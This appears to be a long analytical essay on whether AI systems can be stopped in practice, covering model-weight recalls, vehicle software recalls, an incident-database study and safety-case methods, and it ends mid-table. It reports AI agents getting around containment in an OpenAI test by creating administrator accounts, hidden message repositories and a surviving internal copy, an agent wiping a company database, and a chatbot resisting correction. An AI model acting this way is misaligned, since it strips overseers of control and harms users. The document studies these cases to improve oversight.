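Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and let approved researchers download the weights under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down. In a letter, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), two US senators complained that the model had become available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight".

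Meta tried to stop distribution of the weights. Hugging Face removed copies at Meta's request, and on 20 March Meta sent GitHub, a software-sharing site, a copyright complaint about a program that downloaded the weights (*Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). The next day, GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 repositories that contained the program or versions of it. GitHub could do this quickly because it controlled all the repositories, but it had no control over the torrent or copies on private disks.

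Copies of the weights are still easy to find. The Hugging Face page *huggyllama/llama-7b* offers the smallest of the original models and has a notice that visitors should use the files only if Meta has granted them access. In early 2025 the page showed 193,615 downloads in a month. In June 2026 a mirror of the page showed 189,033. These counts can include repeated and automated downloads, so they don't measure the number of users.

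Meta had little reason to keep hunting for copies after July 2023, when it released the more capable Llama 2 for general download, so the case doesn't establish how much a determined company could achieve. It does show how easily a restricted release can fail. If 1,000 approved recipients each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. Tse and colleagues include controlled downloads for approved users among the alternatives to full release, but this option protects a model only if no recipient leaks it.

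The company Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), researchers found hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train the model, and offenders were using the model to make more. Its writers, who work on AI safety, asked Hugging Face why it hosted the model. In late August 2024 they found that the model's original page was gone. Hugging Face said it hadn't removed the page, and Runway didn't reply.

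The page had recorded more than 6 million downloads in the previous month. Another site, Civitai, still offered the model and hundreds of derivatives, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Volunteers soon put a copy on Hugging Face, last updated on 7 September 2024. When a user reported an error on the original page, a reply on the company's forum recommended that copy. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for the copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November.

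Removing the original page may have contributed to the fall, but newer image generators had also made the model obsolete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that removing a model from hosting sites significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but not motivated ones. In this case it hindered them little, because a model with the same name remained on the same site. Hugging Face could have made access harder by also removing the copies, as GitHub did with LLaMA.

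Safer models did not fix the old one either. Hugging Face encouraged people to use a version that suppresses inappropriate images, and Stability AI, which had funded the work on version 1.5, said its later models had stronger safeguards. People still downloaded the old model millions of times afterward. Many of them probably had harmless reasons, such as using software built around version 1.5, but anyone who wanted the abusive images had a strong reason not to switch.

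### What governments could order

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it and recalling it. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request any of these from the provider of a general-purpose model. It can also fine a provider that doesn't comply. National authorities have similar powers over AI systems.

The Act defines withdrawal of a system as a measure that aims to prevent one in the supply chain from being made available, and recall as a measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. It doesn't define either term separately for models, but if they have similar meanings there, the orders would apply to the following.

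| Order to the provider | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The provider limits who can use it, or for what | The provider limits new downloads from pages it controls |
| Withdraw | The provider stops offering the service | The provider deletes its own pages, but other sites may keep theirs |
| Recall | The provider disables the model for existing users | The provider can only ask people to delete their copies |

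Recall is defined by what a measure *aims* to achieve, so a provider might satisfy an order while many copies survived. The order could still do some good. A criminal with a copy would ignore it, but a hospital or bank would probably delete the model if its provider and a regulator told it to, and inspectors could check.

California's legislature ran into the same limit when it wrote SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". An early version defined this as stopping all copies on computers in any person's possession. Read literally, this would have made it impossible to release weights lawfully, because developers can't stop copies running on other people's computers. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes an amendment that limited the requirement to computers held by the original developer or the operator of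 a computing cluster, and argues that the bill's drafters had always intended this.

The shutdown duty in the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered the training of a model and any models or derivatives "controlled by a developer". The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty did not cover copies that third parties had downloaded. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of this "kill switch" among the parts of the bill that opponents had misrepresented.

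The narrower wording made the duty possible to fulfil, but it also let a developer carry out a "full shutdown" while thousands of downloaded copies kept running. The bill addressed those copies mainly through requirements that applied before release. It would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause critical harm, such as mass casualties. Developers would also have had to test for the effects of later modifications and describe the conditions under which they would order a shutdown.

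Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down a customer's machines, but only when the customer was using enough computing power to train one of the covered models, which is much more than running a copy takes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Under the July 2025 version of its successor, SB 53, developers would only have had to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

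### Why release weights at all

Open-weight models are now close enough to the best hosted ones for these limits to matter. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software-vulnerability research, reports that they trail by about eight months on benchmarks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) compared leading models on programming-contest problems in October. The closed models solved 67 to 70 percent at the first attempt, and the leading open-weight models solved 41 to 62 percent. If an eight-month lag also applied to Fable 5, open-weight models would match it by about February 2027. A government could not then repeat the withdrawal of June 2026 with those models, because there would be nobody it could order to withdraw them.

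The case for releasing weights is nevertheless strong. Outside researchers can use them to check a developer's claims, and some work on a model's internals requires direct access to its parameters. The AuditBench experiments, for example, depended on an open-weight Llama model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open weights also distribute power and reduce single points of failure. Even the senators who criticised Meta over LLaMA accepted that openness can help a larger community find and fix faults, and can keep a few companies from dominating the field.

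Open weights also let people keep working when a supplier fails or refuses them. Hugging Face relied on this in July 2026, when commercial models blocked its analysis of the break-in. A country that runs downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't face the sudden cut-off that worried French politicians in June, because nobody abroad can switch the model off. Nobody can switch off a criminal's copy either, so a developer can't offer this independence and still be able to recall the weights.

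Whether to accept that trade depends partly on how much a release adds to what people can already do. If attackers can get the same help from existing models, one more release does little harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate over successive releases, and they recommend stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

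They also recommend acting while control is still possible. One method is to remove hazardous material from the training data, since a user can't restore an ability that the model never learned. This doesn't prevent the model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. Another method is to release the model in stages. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that helped write the framework, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings. It then opened hosted access more widely and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI has a commercial interest in showing that open releases can be responsible, but the sequence does let a developer withdraw the model if a serious fault emerges during the hosted stages.

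### Tesla's two million repairs

Carmakers have a connection to their products that open-weight developers lack. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of more than two million cars in the United States because of Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but needs a driver's constant supervision. The safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had been investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles since August 2021. NHTSA quotes Tesla's acknowledgement that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

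The remedy was a software update with additional controls and warnings. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla told owners that the update would begin reaching some cars over the air on or shortly after the day of the filing. The recall came about 28 months after the investigation began, so reaching a decision took far longer than starting to deliver the fix.

Nearly all the recalled cars received the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that 1,917,593 of 2,031,220 cars (94.4 percent) had received it by the July 2024 report. The next year's edition gives the number as 2,007,492 (98.8 percent) by January 2026. After two years, 23,728 cars still lacked the remedy, though Tesla listed none of them as unreachable.

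In spring 2024 NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened another into whether the update worked. It asked Tesla for information about the update in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Tesla had reported 20 crashes since sending out the update (Fortune, 2024). When the agency ran its own tests with the cabin camera covered, it was "unable to identify a difference" in when warnings to the driver began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Tesla had also said that part of the remedy was opt-in and easy for drivers to reverse.

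The crashes alone don't prove that the update failed, because some of the two million cars would crash even after a good repair. A fair comparison would need the distances people drove with Autopilot before and after the update. The camera test is more direct, though it covers only one condition. The 98.8 percent delivery figure doesn't show whether the update worked, because Tesla could have reported the same figure for an update that changed nothing.

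### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo owns the driverless taxis it operates, so it doesn't have to persuade other owners to accept an update. In 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, sometimes after first slowing or stopping.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo assures the Austin school district that updates are in place |
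| 17 November 2025 | All 3,067 affected vehicles have the new software |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo formally notifies NHTSA of the recall |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars are involved in further school-bus incidents in Austin |
| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board opens an investigation |

Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) gives the fleet size and the date of the last repair. By the measure that recall reports use, Waymo had therefore finished the recall more than three weeks before filing it.

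In a letter in NHTSA's file, the Austin school district reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one case, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The Washington Times (2025) reported that at least three incidents came after 17 November, when every car had the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) puts the total at 24 by mid-January, while Education Week (2026) gives 23. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine more since May 2025.

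These figures imply 14 violations in Austin up to 5 November and nine or ten in the following ten weeks, which included school holidays. They show no sign of a large improvement, though the comparison is rough because some cars still had the old software until 17 November and the amount of Waymo traffic near buses may have changed. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. That could be true even without a large improvement if human drivers also pass many stopped buses, but the company had told the district that the updates would resolve the problem.

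A few weeks of observation could have tested that assurance. The district's letter reported a rate of 1.5 violations a week. If violations occurred independently at that rate, two school weeks would pass without one only about 5 percent of the time, so two such weeks after every car was updated would have been fair evidence of improvement. Another violation would have given Waymo reason not to treat the fault as fixed. Waymo did test its cars with Austin school buses in December, but violations continued in January.

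As with a monitor's coverage, an update's overall effect is the share of copies it reaches multiplied by the share of failures it prevents in each. If half the users of an open-weight model install a perfect correction, it removes half the problem, or much less if the people doing harm are the ones who refuse it. Waymo's update reached every car, so its effect depended on the share of failures it prevented, which a count of repaired vehicles doesn't measure.

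Waymo could also have prevented the violations while it worked on a better fix by keeping its cars off the road in the mornings and afternoons of school days, as the district had asked. It would have lost some business but kept its service running for the rest of the day. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. The district repeated the request in January and said it was considering legal action. The National Transportation Safety Board was still investigating in September 2026. It intends to recommend ways to prevent similar incidents, but it cannot make Waymo adopt them.

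## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases, with separate rows for recalls of model weights and of vehicle software.

| Case | Possible in theory | Weakest link | Time taken | Who held authority | Did the system work against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch argument | Switch the computers off | Unknown, as the argument names no people or machine | No actual case | Unspecified | Disputed |
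| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | End everyone's access | Decision, for lack of an agreed trigger | About a day to decide, under five hours to carry out | Commerce Department, on a contested reading of export law | No |
| Cutting a data centre's power | Disconnect it from the grid | Detection, then carrying out, as generators take over | No known attempt | No official with a clear power to act fast | Yes, in the invented example |
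| Hugging Face incident | Stop the test | Decision | 22 days from the first alert to the start of the final stop | OpenAI | Agents got around containment, but OpenAI saw no tampering with its monitors' logs |
| EU stop-button duty | Override or halt the system | Detection, as overseers miss errors | 2.7 seconds on average for a driver to respond; the Act sets no limit | Staff assigned by the deployer | No, in the experiments |
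| Interpretability audits | Find a hidden goal in the model's internals | Detection | One to two hours per prompt, when the method works | The developer | Yes, where researchers trained models to conceal |
| Recall of model weights | Erase every copy | Carrying out | Never completed | Nobody, over private copies | No, but people with copies may |
| Recall of vehicle software | Repair the cars or take them off the road | Verification | Tesla took 28 months to reach a recall and two years to update 98.8 percent of cars | Carmaker and regulator | No |

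Every case in the table has a remedy in theory, and the physical act was rarely difficult. The exceptions are electric power and model weights, because whoever gives the order cannot reach every generator or private copy. In the other cases, a better switch would have changed little, because people failed to notice a fault, noticed it and carried on, or acted without checking that the fault had gone. The June withdrawal was the only quick and complete stop, and it involved one operator, a developer that complied and two passive models.

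### What makes a stop easy or hard

A system's actions can make it harder to stop even when it is not trying to avoid shutdown. In July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 file repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI attributes this conduct to the agents' attempts to solve the test.

Perez points out that a model only produces output, which another program carries out using passwords and connections. That program is ordinary software, so staff can stop it by revoking a password or closing an account, whatever the model writes. But they can revoke only the passwords they know about, and the July agents had found passwords on the public internet.

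Deliberate resistance may also be less common than gradual drift, in which an agent takes a series of reasonable-looking steps that ends in a violation. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which resistance to shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16 percent. In another study, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. People may therefore have time to stop a drifting agent if someone is watching the whole sequence.

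The number of operators matters more than the number of copies. GitHub could disable 403 repositories in a day because it controlled them all, but no single operator controls all the private copies of a model. Perez's example of divided control is Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Containing it required voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

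Stopping a system is also different from undoing what it did. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misinterpreted a routine task, causing a 30-hour outage and significant data loss at a rental-management software company. Nobody could have completed an intervention chain in nine seconds. Perez proposes delaying the final effect of such actions, such as by keeping deleted data recoverable. If the company could restore deleted data for a week, the intervention deadline would move from nine seconds to a week, even with the same agent and staff.

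That remedy works for data but not for every harm. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. After people halt the agent, the plants still need days to recover, and the population has nothing else to drink. At a larger scale, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A costly recovery may still be operationally possible for somebody with enough money and preparation. Where recovery is impossible, only measures taken beforehand can help, and Gruetzemacher recommends restricting what an AI could attack.

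People who could stop a system may not know that they should, or may not want to. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, includes an account of a programmer who watched an agent delete files. The agent then said it would run a command to remove everything a certain tool had created. The programmer let it continue because this "looked logical", and the command destroyed the entire infrastructure of a working website. A list of what the command would delete might have prevented this, but a more prominent stop button would not have.

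The essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* is about people lacking the will to shut down an AI system. Its example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The board clearly had the legal power to do this, but opposition from employees and investors led to his return within days. An order to shut down a profitable AI system could meet similar opposition.

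Designers can make stopping less disruptive. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) observes that people avoid emergency stops because interruptions are expensive and restarts are slow. It proposes a second button that briefly pauses the automatic system, after which either the person or the system can resume. Such a button might have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff did not see enough reason to end the test but might have accepted a one-hour pause. It would not have helped the programmer, who saw no reason to interrupt the agent.

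### A larger set of incidents

A few cases chosen to illustrate a distinction can't show how common it is. Perez examined a much larger set, the 1,480 entries in the AI Incident Database as of May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a coding scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. For each incident, both models read the same summary and up to eight reports, then judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it had been feasible.

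Perez fixed these questions before the coding began. The rules for resolving disagreements came later. After both models had finished, Perez reviewed their disagreements on 200 incidents, then deposited the rules in a public registry before applying them to the whole set. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 incidents, and excluding them left 1,213.

In 972 of these incidents, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers made most of the 241 stops. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch. No incident was coded as impossible to stop in principle, so by this measure every system was controllable in theory.

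In some of the unstopped incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the others, either the legal authority to use an existing means of stopping the system or the technology itself was missing. The following breakdown combines the results that Perez reports separately for different levels of autonomy.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
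|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that does not act autonomously | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| System that assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic system | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

The share of incidents with a stop rises with autonomy, from 18 percent for ordinary tools to 32 percent for agentic systems, which here include self-driving cars and patrolling robots. The link remains when Perez controls for the type of harm. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are more wary of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. It may also matter that a robotaxi, unlike a deepfake passed between strangers, has a known owner and often a permit that a regulator can suspend.

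Among the incidents that lacked either the authority or the technology for a stop, the gap was legal in 92 percent of cases of economic harm, 90 percent of societal harm and 83 percent of informational harm, but only 20 percent of physical harm. Perez concludes that agentic systems usually lack the technical means of a stop, which is true of 30 of the 35 agentic incidents in which something was missing. But in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, a stop was available. The most common failure was therefore not using an available stop, as at Davis station and in OpenAI's response of 27 June. Among ordinary tools, a stop was available in only 190 of 728 unstopped incidents.

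### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91 percent of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80 percent, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 percent. Much of the 80 percent agreement could be due to chance, because "no stop" is by far the most common answer. Perez's chance-corrected score for that question is 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This implies that the models would have agreed about 63 percent of the time by chance alone. For feasibility, the score is only 0.32.

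The main finding still holds among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 82.6 percent of which had no stop. However, agreement between the models doesn't guarantee accuracy. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they agreed, chosen mostly from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the coding of five.

The finding that legal gaps outnumber technical ones is much less secure, because it depends on a rule in the coding scheme. The rule required the models to classify harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. But the scheme also recorded that nobody can reliably screen out such content beforehand, which is a technical limit. Both models cited the rule for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If those 249 counted as technical, the legal share of all gaps would fall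 from 80 percent to about 41 percent. Perez reports a milder test that reverses only the 78 cases the rule settled after a disagreement, and there the legal share falls to 68 percent at the lowest.

The breakdown by autonomy has its own weakness, because the models agreed less about how autonomous a system was than about what stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements over agentic systems, so the figure of 47 unused stops depends partly on Perez's judgement of what counts as "available".

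No separate team of people coded the incidents for comparison with Perez's coding. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot of such a comparison, in which two expert reviewers and eight language models classified reports from the same database. The pilot used different categories, so its results can't validate Perez's coding, but applying the same method to Perez's categories could.

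### Stops that never reach a database

Better coding would not correct for how the incidents were selected. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe the database's entries as "harm events to individuals and society". The database also accepts near misses, but an engineer who halts a faulty agent before anyone is hurt has little reason to tell a journalist. Successful stops are therefore less likely to appear in the database than failed ones.

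The effect can be large. Imagine 1,000 dangerous episodes, of which people stop 900 in time. If the database records 80 of the 100 that went unstopped and only 20 of the 900 that people stopped, it will contain 100 incidents, 80 percent of them without a stop. That matches Perez's result, although people stopped 90 percent of the episodes. In general,

true odds of a stop = recorded odds × *k*,

where *k* is how many times likelier an unstopped episode is to enter the database than a stopped one. Perez's recorded odds are 241 to 972, or about one to four. With *k* = 1 the true stop rate would be 20 percent, with *k* = 4 about 50 percent, and with *k* = 36 about 90 percent. Nobody knows *k*. It could even be below 1 for harms that few people notice, such as a biased scoring system that runs for years without a complaint, if a court order stopping such a system is what makes the news.

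A recorded stop may also have come too late. The 241 stops include the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes and Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian. Both prevented further harm, but not the deaths that led to them. What counts as a stop is also hard to decide consistently. The coding includes Uber's suspension but not a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one hitting a child. The stop rate therefore doesn't measure operational controllability.

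Perez found only two examples of resistance in the database: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the chatbot Grok, which kept inserting a political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Other records contain more misbehaviour. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, studied 180,000 transcripts of people using AI between October 2025 and March 2026 (reported in Fortune, 2026). It found 698 cases in which a system departed from its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. Most of these may not have involved resistance to a stop, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But searching transcripts can find misbehaviour that never caused a public harm.

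Perez's snapshot also predates the Hugging Face incident. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries from May through July, about a tenth of the number in the snapshot. Even a future decline in recorded resistance would be ambiguous because, as Perez notes, a more capable system may be better at predicting which attempts people would detect, and may make only those it expects to go undetected.

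### What a failure in practice can prove

People in these cases failed to use a safeguard when they needed it, but that alone doesn't show that nobody should rely on it. The same argument would have us abandon smoke alarms, seat belts and surgical checklists, which all fall short of their ideal, and that would be absurd. The title of the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) is very probably true, but kill switches could still reduce the problem.

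Whether a safeguard's failures refute a safety argument depends on how often it fails and what the argument claims. Suppose that one AI deployment in 100 develops a dangerous fault, that every unstopped fault leads to disaster, and that a developer claims no more than one deployment in 10,000 will end in disaster. For the claim to hold, the developer's means of stopping the system must work at least 99 percent of the time. One that works 99.5 percent of the time is imperfect but good enough. One that works 90 percent of the time still allows a disaster in one deployment in 1,000, so the claim is false, but the developer should certainly keep the safeguard because it prevents nine disasters in ten.

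A single failure rarely shows how large the shortfall is. The riders who passed Steven McCluskey show that people sometimes don't press an escalator's stop button, but not how often. The database can't give the rate either, because it doesn't include cases where someone pressed the button in time.

Some failures are also easy to repair. At Davis station the repair was a reminder campaign, and when the escalator caught a second rider, somebody pressed the button and the rider escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH (2026). OpenAI's new half-hour rule for severe alerts needs only an instruction and enough people on call. By contrast, a developer could not retrieve downloaded weights by issuing an instruction. An argument from practical failure is therefore stronger if it identifies the broken link and shows why repairing it would be slow, expensive or impossible.

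Even an easy repair may not be made, or may not work. Waymo could have kept its cars off the road around school hours without any new technology, but it refused. OpenAI repaired its test environment in early July, but the repair lasted only about a day after the restart.

The agents in that second example were searching for a way out, and evidence from passive systems is a poor guide to such cases. Resistance makes a machine harder to stop if nothing else changes, but open resistance also gives people a reason to act, so people who fail to stop a passive machine would not necessarily do worse against one that openly resists. On 27 June, an agent that visibly fought OpenAI's staff would have been harder to stop but easier to recognise as dangerous, whereas concealed resistance would have made it harder to recognise as well.

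Success in controlling a passive system is also a poor guide to how well the same controls will work against an adversary. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the safety controllers, which bring the plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Perez recounts that they found it only because it accidentally shut down the plant. Even if the controllers had handled every leak and case of overheating perfectly, the plant's operators could have inferred very little from that about how the controllers would perform against an attacker who understood them.

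Complying too readily can be a fault. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only successful shutdowns.

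## How to state a safety claim that holds in practice

The claim that "the agent can be shut down" was true even of the agent that shut itself down for a stranger. A claim this loose is almost impossible to refute, so evidence for it is weak reassurance. Developers of advanced AI increasingly present their claims in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Writing the argument down makes it easier to check, but developers can still treat a possible shutdown as a reliable one.

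### Safety cases for AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Two papers from 2024 worked out what a safety case for advanced AI might contain. One of them, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), names four parts. The *objective* is the standard for what counts as safe enough, the *arguments* are the reasons the system meets it, the *evidence* supports the arguments, and the *scope* is the set of conditions in which all this holds. The system counts as unsafe until the case shows otherwise.

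Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments into four kinds, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond:

- *Inability*: the robber is an infant.
- *Control*: the robber is in jail.
- *Trustworthiness*: the robber doesn't steal.
- *Deference*: the head of a security firm says that the diamond is secure. (For AI, a trusted AI adviser would play this part.)

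They expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as systems become more capable.

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report that it described as roughly a complete case of this kind, and said it knew of none from other developers. In February 2026 it argued that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and gave the unredacted text to an outside evaluator, METR (2026), for review. Outside review matters because a company that needs to convince only itself can always do so, as the blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

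There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics warn that they can give false assurance. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely approves a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk this by writing their cases late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and tests confirm those decisions. Many AI safety cases instead argue that a finished model is safe because its developer looked for problems and didn't find any.

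### Where a case can take the stop for granted

Even an inability argument, which is based on the claim that the model is too weak to do serious harm, can depend on someone stopping the model. A model can become more dangerous after release, when people find better ways to use it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor such advances, which requires keeping the weights secure "so that they can undeploy" a model that becomes dangerous. Secure weights make withdrawal possible, but they are not evidence that somebody will recognise the advance and withdraw the model in time, which the argument also requires.

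A safety case can also include a stop in its description of the system without arguing that it works. In an illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues, an AI assistant flags suspected violations to a member of staff. A real case could easily contain the same sentence. It appears under scope, along with the model's size and training data, so it reads as a fact about the set-up and not as a claim that needs support. It also leaves out what the member of staff does next, which is where the trouble began on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the test continue.

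Conitzer avoids this by including a numbered assumption in the shutdown-valve proof that people "will in fact" stop building stronger systems. Readers who doubt this can then challenge that specific assumption.

A premise can also be true when a developer writes the case and become false later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second such report, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Any argument that relied on those classifiers would have been weaker than it looked during those months. A case therefore has to include a way to find out when a condition no longer holds.

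One way to do this is to list *defeaters*, facts that would undermine a particular claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with a table of defeaters, some still open. According to the table, one control has no earlier practice from which to set a target for how well it should work. Another control restricts how safety and cybersecurity teams may use agents, and its listed defeater is that forbidden use might escape detection. Such a table shows which parts of the case are unfinished.

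### How carmakers count on the driver

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, uses "controllability" to mean something close to operational controllability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the standard's definition, which concerns avoiding a specified harm through "the timely reactions of the driver". Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often drivers are in situations where it could happen, and its controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Events with the worst rating on all three get the strictest safety requirements.

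The controllability rating depends on people, since most drivers might brake too late even if the car's brakes work perfectly. In *Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018), an event is rated C3 if fewer than 90 percent of drivers could control it or avoid the harm. These are average drivers in suitable condition and with ordinary training, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018).

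That paper adds that the rating generally rises to C3 when a car largely drives itself, because the person inside may be unable to take over. The engineers then get no credit for the driver's ability to prevent harm and must make the machine safer. An AI safety case could follow the same rule. If nobody is watching an agent at night, the case should give no credit for human intervention during those hours, however good the stop button is.

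Designers can also keep faults small enough for people's normal reactions to handle. Ellims and Monkhouse were developing an electric motor that sits inside a wheel, where a fault could pull the car to one side. Drivers' reaction times in emergency braking range from about a third of a second to more than four seconds, but drivers correct an unexpected pull on the steering almost by reflex. In 89 test runs with deliberate faults, the reaction times were consistent with a reflex, which takes under half a second. The car's turning rate reached the tolerable limit, taken from earlier research, at a fault of about 600 newton-metres. A designer who keeps faults below that level can rely on a reaction that most people have.

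### How engineers grade a shutdown system

Many industrial plants have automatic safety functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as closing a pipeline when its pressure rises too high. The standard IEC 61508 grades such a function by its average probability of failing when needed. Each grade, called a safety integrity level (SIL), requires this probability to be ten times lower than the previous level does.

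The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) calculates how often the same pipeline system would fail under three sets of assumptions. The system has three pressure sensors, a controller and two valves, either of which can close the line. The first calculation gives one failure in 777 demands. Allowing for more faults that affect several sensors together raises the rate to one in 717, and also allowing for faults that the regular tests can't reveal raises it to one in 295.

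In the example, moving, timing and inspecting the valve reveals about 85 percent of dangerous faults but misses internal leaks, so a valve could pass the test every year and still fail to hold back the gas. A test of an AI shutdown can have the same defect. If staff only check that the public service is offline, they won't notice an internal copy that is still running, such as the one OpenAI found on 29 July.

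These calculations cover random hardware failures, for which engineers have years of data on similar parts. Nobody has comparable data on how often a duty officer at an AI company stops a model in time. The company has to produce its own evidence, most obviously by holding drills.

### What a run of successful drills proves

Suppose a stop fails with probability *p* each time, and that the drills are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a perfect record would be surprising, so a perfect record is evidence that *p* is small. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, we rule out any *p* for which the record had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The boundary is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

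p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a kill switch works in every drill, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 14 percent after 20 drills and about 1 percent after 300. A quick approximation for *n* drills is 3/*n*. After a single success the bound is 95 percent, so one well-publicised test shows that the switch can work but almost nothing about how often it will.

The table applies the formula to the SIL bands, giving the number of flawless drills needed to support the upper limit of each.

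| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Flawless drills needed | Time at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 | about 7 months |
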